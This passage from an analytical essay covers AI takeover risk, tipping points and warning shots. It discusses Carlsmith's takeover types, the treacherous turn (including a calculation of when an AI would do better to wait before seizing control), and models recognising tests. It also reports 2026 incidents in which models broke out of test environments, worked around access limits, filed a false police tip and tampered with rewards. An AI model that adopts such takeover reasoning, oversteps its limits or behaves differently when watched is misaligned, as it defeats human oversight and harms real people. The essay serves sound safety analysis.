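- They should share their most capable systems with several independent stakeholders, so that no small group has sole use of them.
- Governments should set principles for their own use of advanced AI, supervise the leading AI projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers.

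Davidson and colleagues want agreement on these rules early, while no one yet knows who could seize power. At that stage, even powerful people have a selfish reason to accept limits, since others could overthrow them.

Audits are probably the weakest item on the list. An auditor has to find a trigger that the builder deliberately hid, and a system may pass every test because none of them included the trigger. Sharing access conflicts with nonproliferation, because each additional organisation that has a powerful system is another place a thief or a reckless user can get it from. Limiting shared access to a court, a legislature and a few outside auditors would avoid most of this problem while still breaking a monopoly.

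A plotter who relied on AI would also take a serious risk. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotter would have to trust the AI systems to seize power and could not easily use people to keep them in check. Systems with goals of their own could then keep the power for themselves.

### Four ways for AI systems to take control

In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) examines the claim that people will get only one attempt at making AI systems safe once those systems could take power on their own behalf. He starts from the *decisive strategic advantage*, a position from which an actor would succeed in taking control of the world if it tried. He distinguishes four types of this advantage by who would have to act.

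| Type | Who must act | How fast | Could humans intervene midway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent | At any pace that suits it | No, its attempt would succeed |
| Coordination | A set of agents that can agree to act together | At a time they choose | No, if all of them take part |
| Short-term correlation | Several agents, each acting for itself | Within a short period, such as days | They might stop one agent, but not all of them in time |
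| Long-term correlation | Several agents, each acting for itself | Over a long period, such as months | Yes, between one agent's attempt and the next |

The answers for the first two types follow from the definition of a decisive strategic advantage. An AI does not have one if humans can notice its attempt and stop it. Defenders must therefore keep an AI from gaining this advantage, and Carlsmith thinks they can do so for a single agent if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to it. He adds that the advantage is a matter of degree. Each new AI system may have a better chance of succeeding than the last, with no particular day on which the danger begins.

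A coordination advantage is harder to avoid than a unilateral one, because defending against a unilateral advantage can create it. Stopping a superintelligent hacker may take a superintelligent defender, and supervising an AI whose work people cannot follow may take another AI. If only agents B, C and D can hold back agent A, then the four together might defeat everyone else. Carlsmith notes that they would also have to be able to coordinate, which may require private channels that people could deny them. Simpler AI tools that pursue no goals could also do some of the guarding. He still considers it likely that some set of agents will eventually have this kind of advantage if AI development continues unabated.

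Human armies are already in a similar position within their own countries. No general can take over alone, but enough officers acting together usually could. Carlsmith suggests asking how much of people's comfort with this comes from the officers' good intentions and how much from other obstacles. Singh would answer that the obstacle is often each officer's uncertainty about what the others will do. Copies of an AI system that can predict each other's choices might have much less of this uncertainty.

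Correlated attempts require no plan among the agents. A war or a natural disaster could make a grab for power more attractive to many of them at once. One agent's visible attempt could do the same, because it weakens the defenders and because the others may want a share of the gains. This resembles Granovetter's model of riots, in which each person joins once enough others have, but nobody has measured the AI agents' thresholds. If the attempts come six months apart, people may have contained the first agent and recovered full control before the second moves, but they may not have time to do so if the attempts come within a few days. Correlation over months is the only one of the four types in which detect-and-respond has a good chance of working, and people would still have to recognise the first attempt as a grab for power.

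One commenter on Carlsmith's post objects that people could lose meaningful control without any set of AIs gaining such an advantage, because competition favours whoever hands the most decisions to AIs. Carlsmith's types don't cover that case.

### Divided authority on shared systems

Constitutions guard against seizures of power by dividing authority, so that a would-be ruler needs several organisations to cooperate, and each can refuse. Suppose a president needs the army, the police, the courts, the tax office and the state broadcaster to accept an illegal order, and each has an independent 10% chance of doing so. The chance that all five accept is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Singh's evidence suggests that the real figure is much higher, because people in such organisations watch each other and prefer to be on the winning side. But dividing authority still helps as long as some of them decide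 for themselves.

If all five organisations run on the same AI system, and there is a 1% chance that someone has built a secret loyalty into it, then the chance that all five obey is at least one in 100. That is a thousand times the earlier figure, even though authority is formally as divided as before. Carlsmith counts copies of an AI as one agent if they share a lineage and work towards the same outcome in the world, wherever they run. Five organisations using such copies would therefore face a unilateral advantage, the type that requires only one agent to act.

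Buying AI systems from several providers helps if seizing control requires all five organisations, but it can hurt if one is enough. With five unrelated systems, each with a 1% chance of a secret loyalty, the chance that at least one is compromised is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9%. The value of using several providers therefore depends on how the other four organisations respond when one tries to seize control. Human officers might join it because they think it has won. AI systems that reliably follow the law would never join, no matter how many others had, so in this respect they could protect a state better than people do.

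That protection depends on the systems correctly identifying whose orders are lawful, which is often what the two sides of a coup disagree about. After a disputed election, two people may each claim to be president. Human officers would probably split between them or wait, but identical AI systems would all reach the same answer within seconds. If that answer were wrong, every organisation using them would fail for the same reason, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

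Foreign forces can also help stop a coup. In late 2025, a coup attempt in Benin failed after regional security forces and the Nigerian Air Force intervened, according to the defence magazine ADF. Benin's neighbours could respond because the plotters did not control those countries' forces. If the armed forces of a country and its neighbour used the same AI system, a secret loyalty in that system would remove this protection as well.

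## Thresholds crossed without warning

Coordinated attacks and coups are sudden because somebody plans them that way, but a slow, public cause can also have an abrupt effect. In Granovetter's riot, for example, nobody was hiding anything, yet a slight change in one person's threshold decided whether the whole crowd joined in.

A *tipping point* is the level at which a slowly changing condition causes a system to shift into a very different state. Since the early 2000s, researchers who study lakes, the climate and epileptic seizures have looked for signs that a tipping point is near. Their results give some idea of how much warning a society could expect even if nobody were trying to deceive it.

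### The simplest tipping model

The simplest model of a tipping point is one equation:

dx/dt = r + x²

Here x is the state of the system, such as the amount of algae in a lake, and r is the slowly changing condition, such as the fertiliser washing into it. When r is negative, x can stay constant at two values, −√(−r) and +√(−r). The lower value is stable, so x returns to it after a small push. The upper value is a boundary above which x grows without limit. The two values meet when r reaches zero, and when r is positive there is no value at which x stays constant.

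Near the stable state, a disturbance decays at a rate of 2√(−r). At r = −1 the rate is 2, and the disturbance halves in 0.35 units of time. At r = −0.01 the rate is 0.2, and halving takes 3.5 units. The distance from the stable state to the boundary is also 2√(−r), so it shrinks from 2 to 0.2.

Small shocks constantly hit real systems and keep x jittering around its stable value. For weak shocks of strength σ and a recovery rate λ, the variance of the jitter is σ²/(2λ). Moving r from −1 to −0.01 cuts λ tenfold and so raises the variance tenfold. The typical size of the jitter, the square root of the variance, grows by a factor of about 3.2, while the safety margin shrinks to a tenth of its original size. Shocks will therefore usually tip the system a little before r reaches zero.

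If r then rises to +0.01, x takes about 16 units of time to go from −0.1 to 0.1 without shocks, another 7 to reach 1, and roughly one more to go to infinity. A real lake would instead settle into a new, murky state. The system recovers if responders return r to −0.01 before x passes 0.1, which gives them about 16 units. A stronger remedy gives them longer, since cutting r to −1 would work until x reaches 1. For most of that time, however, the slow drift doesn't look like an emergency.

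### Signals from slow recovery

The slowing appears before the threshold, so it could serve as a warning. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviewed the evidence for three signs that a system is losing stability: it recovers more slowly from disturbances, its variance rises, and its autocorrelation rises, meaning that each measurement resembles the previous one more closely. In the simple model, with one measurement per unit of time, autocorrelation would rise from 0.14 at r = −1 to 0.82 at r = −0.01.

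In one of their simulations, raising the harvest rate on a population from 1 to 2.6 increased the standard deviation of its size from 0.016 to 0.091 and the autocorrelation from 0.76 to 0.90. In real data, they reported that autocorrelation had risen before each of eight abrupt climate changes in the distant past, and that the variance of a patient's brain signals can rise minutes before an epileptic seizure.

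Very different systems slow down in the same way near this kind of threshold, so people can look for the slowdown without understanding the mechanism. But the slowdown doesn't show when the change will come, and detecting it may take a long series of measurements. In financial markets the warning signs may also disappear, since traders who discover a reliable pattern trade on it until it is gone.

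### Shocks and speed

*Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguished three ways for a system to tip. A slow change can remove the stable state, as in the model above. Random shocks can push the system out of a state that is still stable. The stable state can also move too fast for the system to follow. The paper saw no reason to expect the usual warning signals in the second and third cases, because neither requires any loss of stability.

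As an example of tipping by shock, suppose r stays at −1 and one unusually large shock carries x past the boundary. The recovery rate was constant at 2 until the shock, so there was no slowing to detect beforehand.

Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points*, argued that some of the largest known climate jumps happened without warning. They examined a detailed Greenland ice-core record of the last ice age, when the climate repeatedly switched between a cold and a warm state, and found that neither variance nor autocorrelation rose significantly before the jumps. They also disputed the earlier finding of warning signs before eight climate changes, because it rested on autocorrelation alone. They argued that both measures should rise near a true threshold, so a rise in only one should not count as a warning.

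An analyst who looks back only at records that ended in a random jump will often find an apparent build-up, because a large excursion has to pass through the values between its start and its end. The researcher Drake suggested using that build-up for forecasting. Boettiger and Hastings (2013), in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions*, replied that the same pattern precedes any large random excursion, even in systems with only one stable state and therefore no other state to tip into.

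Tipping by speed is less intuitive. Ashwin and colleagues used almost the same equation as the simple model, but let the stable state itself move at a steady speed v. If y is the position of the system relative to that moving state, suitably measured, then

dy/dt = y² + (v − μ)

where μ is a fixed number that sets how strongly the system recovers. This is the simple model again with r = v − μ. Take μ = 1. If the movement stopped at any moment, the system would settle down at the healthy rate of 2. Yet once v exceeds 1, it falls behind and escapes. No particular position is dangerous, only the speed. In a simple climate model, the same researchers moved conditions between the same two end points at slightly different rates. At a rate of 0.18 per year the temperature returned to its stable value, and at 0.19 it ran away.

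Specialists disagree about whether tipping caused by speed gives any warning. Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues (2025), in *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points*, say that the usual signals cannot anticipate it, while Ashwin and colleagues expected them to work when the speed is steady. Judging by the equation, both could be right. A system moving steadily at 0.99 has an effective r of −0.01 and recovers slowly from shocks. If the speed jumps from 0.5 to 1.5 overnight, the system crosses the threshold with no gradual approach to observe.

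Thresholds that depend on the speed of change are probably the type that matters most for AI, although the comparison is only an analogy. Courts, insurers and security teams might adapt to any given level of AI capability if it came slowly, but fail to cope if the same level came within a year. In that case, a regulator would need to track how fast capability was rising rather than watch for a dangerous level.

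### How well the signals have worked

*Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems* (Dakos, Boulton and colleagues, 2024) screened 887 publications and found 229 that applied early warning signals to real data. Of these, 67.8% reported success and 3.4% reported failure, with most of the rest mixed. Dakos and colleagues advise caution about these results because most of the studies looked back at known tipping points, many used simple systems or controlled laboratory conditions, and journals prefer positive results.

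Early warning signals did much worse in a test on lakes. For *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) used long plankton records from nine lakes, including periods without abrupt changes. They prepared the data in the way that most favored the signals, but most signals still did no better than chance. Methods that combined several species did slightly better, and a machine-learning model did poorly. This was partly because few of the abrupt changes in these lakes were of the kind the theory describes.

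False alarms are the opposite problem, because recovery can also slow down before a smooth, reversible change. Rietkerk and colleagues compare this to a car alarm, which a burglary will probably set off but a passing lorry sets off more often. In their invented example, which uses a simplified model of the Atlantic Ocean's circulation, an upward trend in the signal passes the usual test of statistical significance. This could be misread as a 95% chance of tipping. But in their set-up the trend is about five times more likely if no tipping point is coming, and experts already thought tipping was half as likely as not tipping. The odds of tipping are then 0.5 × 0.191, or about 0.096, which is a probability of 8.7%. Other assumptions could lead to the opposite conclusion.

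The warning signal can even reverse. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) describes systems that recover faster as a transition approaches. This can happen when a slow change moves the boundary closer to the stable state without weakening the pull towards that state. Variance then falls, and someone watching for rising variance would conclude that the system was becoming safer.

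Such an alarm is a reason to investigate, but the absence of one is very little evidence of safety unless someone already knows which type of tipping to expect. The methods also need many measurements of one system as it recovers from small disturbances. AI developers replace their models too often to collect these measurements, so anyone looking for a threshold in AI capability has to measure the capability itself.

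### A task with a hundred steps

Suppose a task has 100 steps, all of which must go right, and an AI system completes each one with the same independent probability p. It finishes the task with probability p¹⁰⁰. At 90% reliability per step, that is about 0.003%. At 99%, it is 37%. A tester who measured only finished tasks would see the system go from useless to fairly capable, even though its reliability per step had risen by only nine percentage points.

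The table shows the same thing when the error rate halves from one version of the system to the next.

| Error rate per step | Chance of finishing all 100 steps | Chance of at least one success in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | 0.05% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 11% |
| 2.5% | 8% | 81% |
| 1.25% | 28% | 99.9% |
| 0.625% | 53% | Over 99.9% |

If each version gets twenty attempts, the first two will most likely fail every time and the third will sometimes succeed. The error rate falls steadily throughout, so anyone who plotted it could guess roughly when the successes would start. This is why it helps to measure components as well as outcomes, especially when setting a *tripwire*, a measured level at which developers have agreed to respond. A tripwire based on completed tasks may give them only one version's notice.

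Component scores can mislead too, especially averages. A system that performs the first 99 steps of a 100-step task perfectly but always fails the last has an average reliability of 99% per step, yet it never finishes the task. When a later version performs that step reliably, the success rate goes from zero to 100% while the average rises by one percentage point. Testers need to know which step is preventing success, and this requires a good account of the task.

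Such a jump doesn't require a new model. After the developer has finished testing, a customer might add a program that catches and repairs nine in ten mistakes. A system that was 90% reliable per step would then be 99% reliable, and its chance of completing a 100-step task would rise from 0.003% to 37%.

Researchers have argued over similar jumps in language models' abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks that small models could barely do and larger ones suddenly could. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) attributed much of the suddenness to the scoring. If a long sum earns credit only when every digit is right, steady progress on single digits looks like a leap. With partial credit, scores rose much more smoothly as models grew.

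The reply was good news for forecasting, because a smooth curve can be extrapolated. It is less reassuring about harm, because a half-finished cyberattack may do no damage, so the all-or-nothing score can be the more relevant measure.

In the 2025 paper *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave language models the plan and the facts for a long task, so the models only had to carry it out. Small gains in accuracy per step led to large gains in the length of task a model could finish. But accuracy also fell as a task went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Larger models had the same weakness, while models that reasoned before answering largely avoided it. Estimating success on a long task by multiplying a short test's result by itself 100 times can therefore give too high a figure for some models and a fair one for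 others.

Rosie Zhao and colleagues found another source of jumps in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, also from 2025. They trained many small models that differed only in their random starting point. At some sizes the models fell into two groups, one that learned the task and one that did not. The share in the successful group changed gradually with size. A developer who trains only one large model may get a model from either group.

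All of this assumes that a model tries its best in the test. A model that deliberately underperformed would hide its progress on single steps as well as on finished tasks.

### Quiet years after the threshold

In the cases discussed so far, harm follows soon after the threshold is crossed. *Catastrophes, delays, and learning* (Liski and Salanié, 2026) studies what happens when the harm is delayed. In its economic model, a planner controls a quantity, such as the greenhouse gas in the atmosphere or the number of people infected in a pandemic. Raising it brings benefits, but beyond an unknown level it triggers a catastrophe, which arrives after a random delay. The planner can observe the catastrophe but not the trigger. Liski and Salanié compare this to skating on thin ice, where the first crack comes some time before the ice breaks.

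They define the *legacy of the past* as the probability that earlier steps have already triggered the catastrophe, given that it has not yet happened. For a single step taken t years ago,

legacy = F·e^(−t/m) / (1 − F + F·e^(−t/m))

where F is the probability, judged beforehand, that the step crossed the threshold, and m is the average delay in years. Take F = 20% and m = 10. After one quiet year, the legacy has fallen only from 20% to 18.4%. After ten years it is 8.4%, and after twenty it is still 3.3%. One quiet year proves little because 90% of the worlds in which the step did cross the threshold would have been quiet too.

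The timing of the risk matters as much as the total. Suppose the planner had instead spread the same 20% evenly over ten yearly steps, the latest a year ago. After ten years without a catastrophe, the legacy would be about 13%, compared with 8.4% if all the risk came at the start. Each new step adds to the legacy, however long the planner has gone without a catastrophe. AI developers are in much the same position if thresholds of this kind exist, because they spent most of their years without a catastrophe running weaker systems than they run now.

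Survival is still evidence, and ignoring it would also be a mistake. Guillouet and Martimort (2026) reach a similar view in *Acting in the Darkness*, using a model in which passing the tipping point makes a catastrophe more likely but not certain. But how quickly survival becomes reassuring depends on the delay between passing the tipping point and the catastrophe. Liski and Salanié assume, for tractability, that a triggered catastrophe is equally likely to arrive in any year. If every delay lasted exactly ten years, nine quiet years after a step would be no evidence about whether that step had triggered a catastrophe.

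The best response to a high legacy depends on whether retreat would reduce the damage. If it would, as when a skater turns back and is closer to the shore when the ice breaks, Liski and Salanié find that a sharp early retreat can be best. The planner can cautiously advance again once enough time has passed without a catastrophe. If retreat would hardly help, a higher legacy makes the best policy less cautious, because the planner may as well enjoy the benefits while they last. Liski and Salanié call this fatalism, and it follows partly from their assumption that nobody can cancel a catastrophe once it has been triggered.

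Some thresholds may be reversible for a time after they are crossed. Suppose electricity companies gradually let AI systems run their grids, and the engineers who could run them by hand retire. At some point, too few remain to restart the grid after a serious failure. The power stays on that day and perhaps for years afterwards, so counting blackouts would not reveal the problem. The companies could still train new engineers before a failure, but only if someone was tracking how many remained.

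## Whether smaller failures come first

A *warning shot* is a smaller failure, noticed in time, that reveals a larger danger. For example, if engineers took far too long to fix a small local blackout, the power company would learn before a large blackout that too few of them could restart a grid by hand. Warning shots could make detect-and-respond work even against a decisive event. If smaller failures of the same sort usually come first, D + R only has to be shorter than the time between the first small failure and the large one. But several writers on AI risk doubt that warning shots will precede the worst dangers, or that people would make good use of them.

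### One attempt

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that trial and error cannot work against threats to humanity's survival, because nobody would survive to learn from the error. He thought people's attitudes to risk came from hazards that had struck many times, such as poisonous foods, car accidents and volcanic eruptions. Those attitudes are therefore a poor guide to a disaster that can happen only once.

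Twenty years later, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the argument to *alignment*, the work of giving AI systems the goals their makers intend. He wrote that developers must get it right on the "first critical try", the first time they run a system that could kill everyone if its goals were wrong. He and Nate Soares develop this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and in an online supplement, *A Closer Look at Before and After*. They distinguish the period Before, when an AI system is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction, from the period After, when it could do so if it preferred to. Developers' methods have to work After, although they can be tested only Before.

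The supplement compares this to choosing a dictator. Suppose you are thinking of giving your co-worker Bob absolute power over the country, and you first make him mock dictator of your town. Bob behaves well, but the townspeople are watching and can still beat him up and deny him the job. He has never been able to send the army to intimidate parliament, so you have not seen whether he would.

Developers could try to trick an AI into believing that it could seize power. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this tests only systems weak enough to be fooled. An AI that is told it has a weapon is also in a different position from one that built the weapon and understands it in detail. They add that a long record of success can end abruptly in new conditions. Newton's mechanics made excellent predictions for two centuries, but it would give wrong results for a spacecraft travelling at close to the speed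 of light. The only earlier hints of this were small anomalies, such as a discrepancy in Mercury's orbit.

The argument doesn't require a sudden leap in AI, because even if systems improve gradually, one of them will be the first that could win. But the argument doesn't show how much that moment would differ from the tests. Few passengers worry about being on an airliner's first passenger flight, even though it also differs from every test flight.

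### Practice in safer conditions

One of Carlsmith's several replies in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* is that we can't conclude a failure is likely just because it would be final. Anyone who sips from a new bottle of water is making a first critical try, because they could not learn from the mistake if the water contained a deadly poison. They have little to fear, though, because the water is very unlikely to be poisoned.

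Carlsmith also points out that people learn from failures short of the final one. For instance, developers might catch an AI system trying to take control and study what it did. People also sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, usually by practising where less is at stake, in conditions similar enough that they can be confident before the real attempt.

Yudkowsky and Soares use the same space programme to argue the other side. *Will there be warning shots?*, another part of their supplement, describes the fire that killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 during a launch rehearsal in January 1967. Engineers concluded that the fire probably started at a silver-plated wire near a leaky cooling line. The door had rubbed away the wire's insulation, and the cabin was full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven spacecraft that NASA later sent to land on the moon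 succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares think NASA could learn from the fire because its engineers understood every component. They say that when an AI model misbehaves, its developer typically retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside.

Both sides therefore accept that practice can be enough, but they disagree about whether AI developers can learn enough from it. Carlsmith points out that an AI system might work against attempts to discover its motives, which may be the greatest obstacle and is one the moon landing did not involve.

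The first critical try would also probably not be the last, because developers may go on to build something more powerful. If each of twenty generations of AI has a 98% chance of being safe, the chance that all twenty are safe is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If developers instead learn enough to halve the chance of failure each time, from 2% to 1% to 0.5% and so on, that chance rises to about 96%. Learning between attempts can therefore greatly improve the odds even when no one could survive a failed attempt, though the lessons have to come from successes and smaller failures.

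### 126 small events for each large one

Statistics give a reason to expect lesser failures. In many kinds of disaster, the number of events of at least size x is roughly proportional to x^(−α), a pattern called a *power law*. Events above one size then outnumber those at least 1,000 times larger by

1,000^α

For α = 0.7, this ratio is about 126 to 1. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2010) found an exponent of about 0.7 for the number of people whose personal data was lost in each breach.

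If the events are independent, the first one above the lower size has a one in 126 chance (about 0.8%) of being at least 1,000 times that size. The chance that at least ten smaller events come first is 92%. These results depend heavily on the exponent. The one in 126 chance becomes one in 1,000 at α = 1 and about one in 8 at α = 0.3.

The calculation assumes that one pattern covers both small and large events. The physicist Didier Sornette argued in 2009 that this assumption often fails for the largest events. He used the term *dragon kings* for extreme events that are far larger than the pattern of smaller events would suggest, because an additional mechanism produced them. Paris, for example, is much bigger than one would expect from the sizes of other French cities.

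Nuclear accidents may be a more relevant case. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2017) studied 175 incidents and accidents. After the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, the median cost of an accident fell by a factor of about 3.5, but the most expensive accidents became more extreme relative to the rest. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events combined. One possible explanation is that engineers got better at stopping ordinary faults early, and the few they failed to stop escalated. Two disasters are too few to settle this, but if the explanation is right, a safety programme that prevents small failures can also leave people with fewer warnings of a large one.

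Sornette was fairly optimistic about predicting dragon kings because he thought the mechanisms behind them, such as feedback that drives a system towards a tipping point, often leave signs beforehand. But early warning signals have a mixed record in real data, as the test on nine lakes showed.

For AI, the statistical case for expecting smaller failures first is strongest for accidents and ordinary misuse, since both come in every size, but a seizure of control might not. Suppose AI accidents follow a power law with α = 0.7, and deliberate takeovers are a separate process with no small versions. An analyst could then record a thousand accidents, find that they fit the curve perfectly, and still learn nothing about how likely a takeover was.

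### Waiting for a better chance

An AI system that planned a takeover would have a reason to avoid small attempts. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described the *treacherous turn*. While it is weak, an AI with bad goals behaves just as a well-intentioned one would, because its developers would otherwise change it or switch it off. It strikes once it is strong enough to win. Bostrom imagined a history in which each smarter generation of AI caused fewer accidents, so developers reasonably concluded that smarter systems were safer.

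Whether to wait depends on the odds. Let p be the system's chance of success if it acts now and q its chance if it acts later. Let s be the chance that it survives until then with its goals intact and its plans undiscovered. If success is worth the same at either time and failure is worth nothing, waiting beats acting when

s × q > p

Take p = 5%, q = 60% and s = 50%. Waiting gives a 30% chance of success, six times as high as acting now. But if the developer plans to replace the system next month, s might be only 5%. Waiting then gives a 3% chance, so the system is more likely to succeed if it acts now, even though it will fail 95% of the time. Those failures would be very informative warning shots because people would see an actual attempt to take control.

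Frequently replacing models could therefore expose hidden intentions while the systems are still weak. A rival AI that might seize power first would have a similar effect because it also lowers s. But the method is risky because an early attempt is a warning only if it fails, and at p = 40% the risk of it succeeding would be far too high.

Several things could make the system more patient. Bostrom noted that an AI might not mind being shut down if it expected its developers to give its successor similar goals. In that case, s is the chance that the goals survive, which could be high even if each model lasts only a few months. An AI that gets most of what it wants by cooperating also has less reason to gamble, now or later.

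Having many systems makes an early slip more likely, provided they err independently. If 1,000 copies each have a 0.5% chance of wrongly judging that it is time to act, the chance that at least one acts too soon is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or 99.3%. If they all reason identically from the same evidence, the chance is still 0.5%.

Some researchers find the treacherous turn implausible for another reason. A system that still fails at much of its ordinary work would have to hide its intentions perfectly through many generations of models. They expect deception to improve gradually, like other skills, so there would be evidence of clumsy early attempts. This is a good argument about systems that are bad at deception now, but it is less reassuring about a system that develops harmful intentions only after it has become good at hiding them.

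### A hundred clean tests

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new system is hiding bad intentions. It passes 100 tests. If a system with bad intentions would give itself away in 1% of tests, and one without them never fails, the chance that it is hiding something becomes

0.1 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ / (0.1 × 0.99¹⁰⁰ + 0.9) ≈ 3.9%

If it would slip in only 0.01% of tests, the answer is 9.9%, and the developer has learned almost nothing from the 100 tests. Lowering that figure to 3.9% would take about 10,000 tests.

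The result is harder to interpret because the developer doesn't know the slip rate. If systems with bad intentions are equally likely to be clumsy, slipping in 1% of tests, or careful, slipping in 0.01%, then 100 clean tests lower the chance of bad intent to 7.0%. Careful systems then account for 73% of the remaining risk, up from half, so further tests of the same sort will reduce it by less and less.

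The calculation also treats the tests as independent. If a system behaves well because it has recognised the tests' general style, 100 tests provide little more evidence than one. A developer would learn more from a few tests that differ greatly from each other, or from another kind of evidence, such as examining what goes on inside the model.

### Models that recognise a test

AI models sometimes recognise tests and behave differently as a result. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues, from OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research, tried to train two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, not to take *covert actions*, such as deliberately withholding or distorting information that mattered to a task. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* describes how they taught the models a set of principles against deception and had them reason about those principles before acting.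 In 26 kinds of test that differed from the training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

That is roughly a thirtyfold improvement, but the models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned that they were probably being tested. When the researchers edited this reasoning, models took fewer covert actions if it suggested a test and more if it suggested real use. Part of the improvement may therefore come from models behaving well because they suspect they are being tested, and the study could not fully separate this from a real change in their goals.

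Anthropic ran into the same difficulty when it tested a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in extreme scenarios where the model could commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone for financial crimes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for the model, in a passage quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, reports that Haiku 4.5 often remarked in all three kinds of scenario that it was in a test. Anthropic suspected that the model also recognized the tests when it did not mention them. The company left out the full results because it did not trust them to show how the model would behave in a real situation.

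In 2026, models made the opposite mistake. That September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security exercises. The company had told them they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that everything was simulated, despite good evidence that it was not. When researchers replayed the episode with clearer evidence, the model acknowledged that it might do real harm and usually carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic called this biased reasoning and a reckless determination to finish the task.

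Anthropic then rebuilt the situation as an actual simulation. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30%. But the newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which this time was true, so this experiment doesn't show what they would do in a real system. A test can therefore make a model look safer than it is if the model behaves well because it suspects a test, or more dangerous than it is if the model acts recklessly because it thinks nothing is real.

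### The failures of 2026

Even a visible failure gives no warning until somebody looks at it. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), this led Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own test runs, and it found that three of its models had compromised the systems of three organisations. In August, Anthropic came across records that the review had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then widened its search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. The January incident went undetected for about seven months, and it might have gone undetected for longer without OpenAI's disclosure.

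In a separate case, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions beyond the agreed limits in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. At that rate, about 21%, ten runs would reveal the problem about 90% of the time. But Anthropic's pre-release checks had given no warning of the other four incidents, because they had never included an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the rules. Thousands more tests without that situation would not have helped.

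Most of the failures described in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) were much milder. In some cases Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. In others it submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or a token, or used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web access. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It described most of the behaviour as "persistence", in which a model that cannot complete a task works around an obstacle instead of stopping.

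The best-known case involves Haiku 4.5, the model that had recognised the blackmail tests. It was inventing example tasks and performing them on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, though the site gave no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, giving personal data and making purchases, but according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), they did not prohibit submitting forms.

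CBS News reported that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event. The police put the delay in detecting and reporting the tip at two months and called it "unacceptable". Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that no investigator wasted time on the tip, because the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The spam filter limited the harm even though no one knew that an AI had written the message. A detection time of 81 days did little damage here, but it would be far too slow to stop a harm that became irreversible within a week.

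These incidents support the view that AI will fail visibly before it fails disastrously. The models were clumsy, and Anthropic found no coordination between models, no attempt to evade oversight and no goal beyond the assigned exercise in the four hacking incidents. For the same reason, the incidents are weak evidence about the treacherous turn. A system that was waiting for a better chance would not have made these mistakes, or would have stopped making them once it learned that people were watching.

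### Deception as an engineering problem

Narayanan and Kapoor call deception by AI systems an important but ordinary engineering problem for developers to work on before and after release. They argue that defenders have several advantages because developers can examine the inside of a system, use AI to detect deception, and add protections outside the system that work even if it deceives them.

Some of the evidence from 2026 supports them. Anthropic found that biased reasoning had generally declined from one production model to the next, and that extra alignment training reduced it. The company's new monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour in the incidents. Developers can also create failures on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training a model on 80 flawed exercises that rewarded cheating. In simulations,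 the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own rewards, while the company's public models did nothing as severe. Engineers can study such a model without waiting for an accident, but it resembles a system that hides its intentions only to the extent that they knew what to imitate.

Other findings show how engineers can fail to solve an engineering problem. One of Anthropic's newer monitors reads a model's reasoning after the event. When the company tried it on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated and so missed the incident. Training environments were also multiplying faster than the company could check them, and human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct alarms as false. If deception is an engineering problem, there are good grounds to expect progress, but that progress may not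 come before a system is capable enough to win.

### When a warning changes policy

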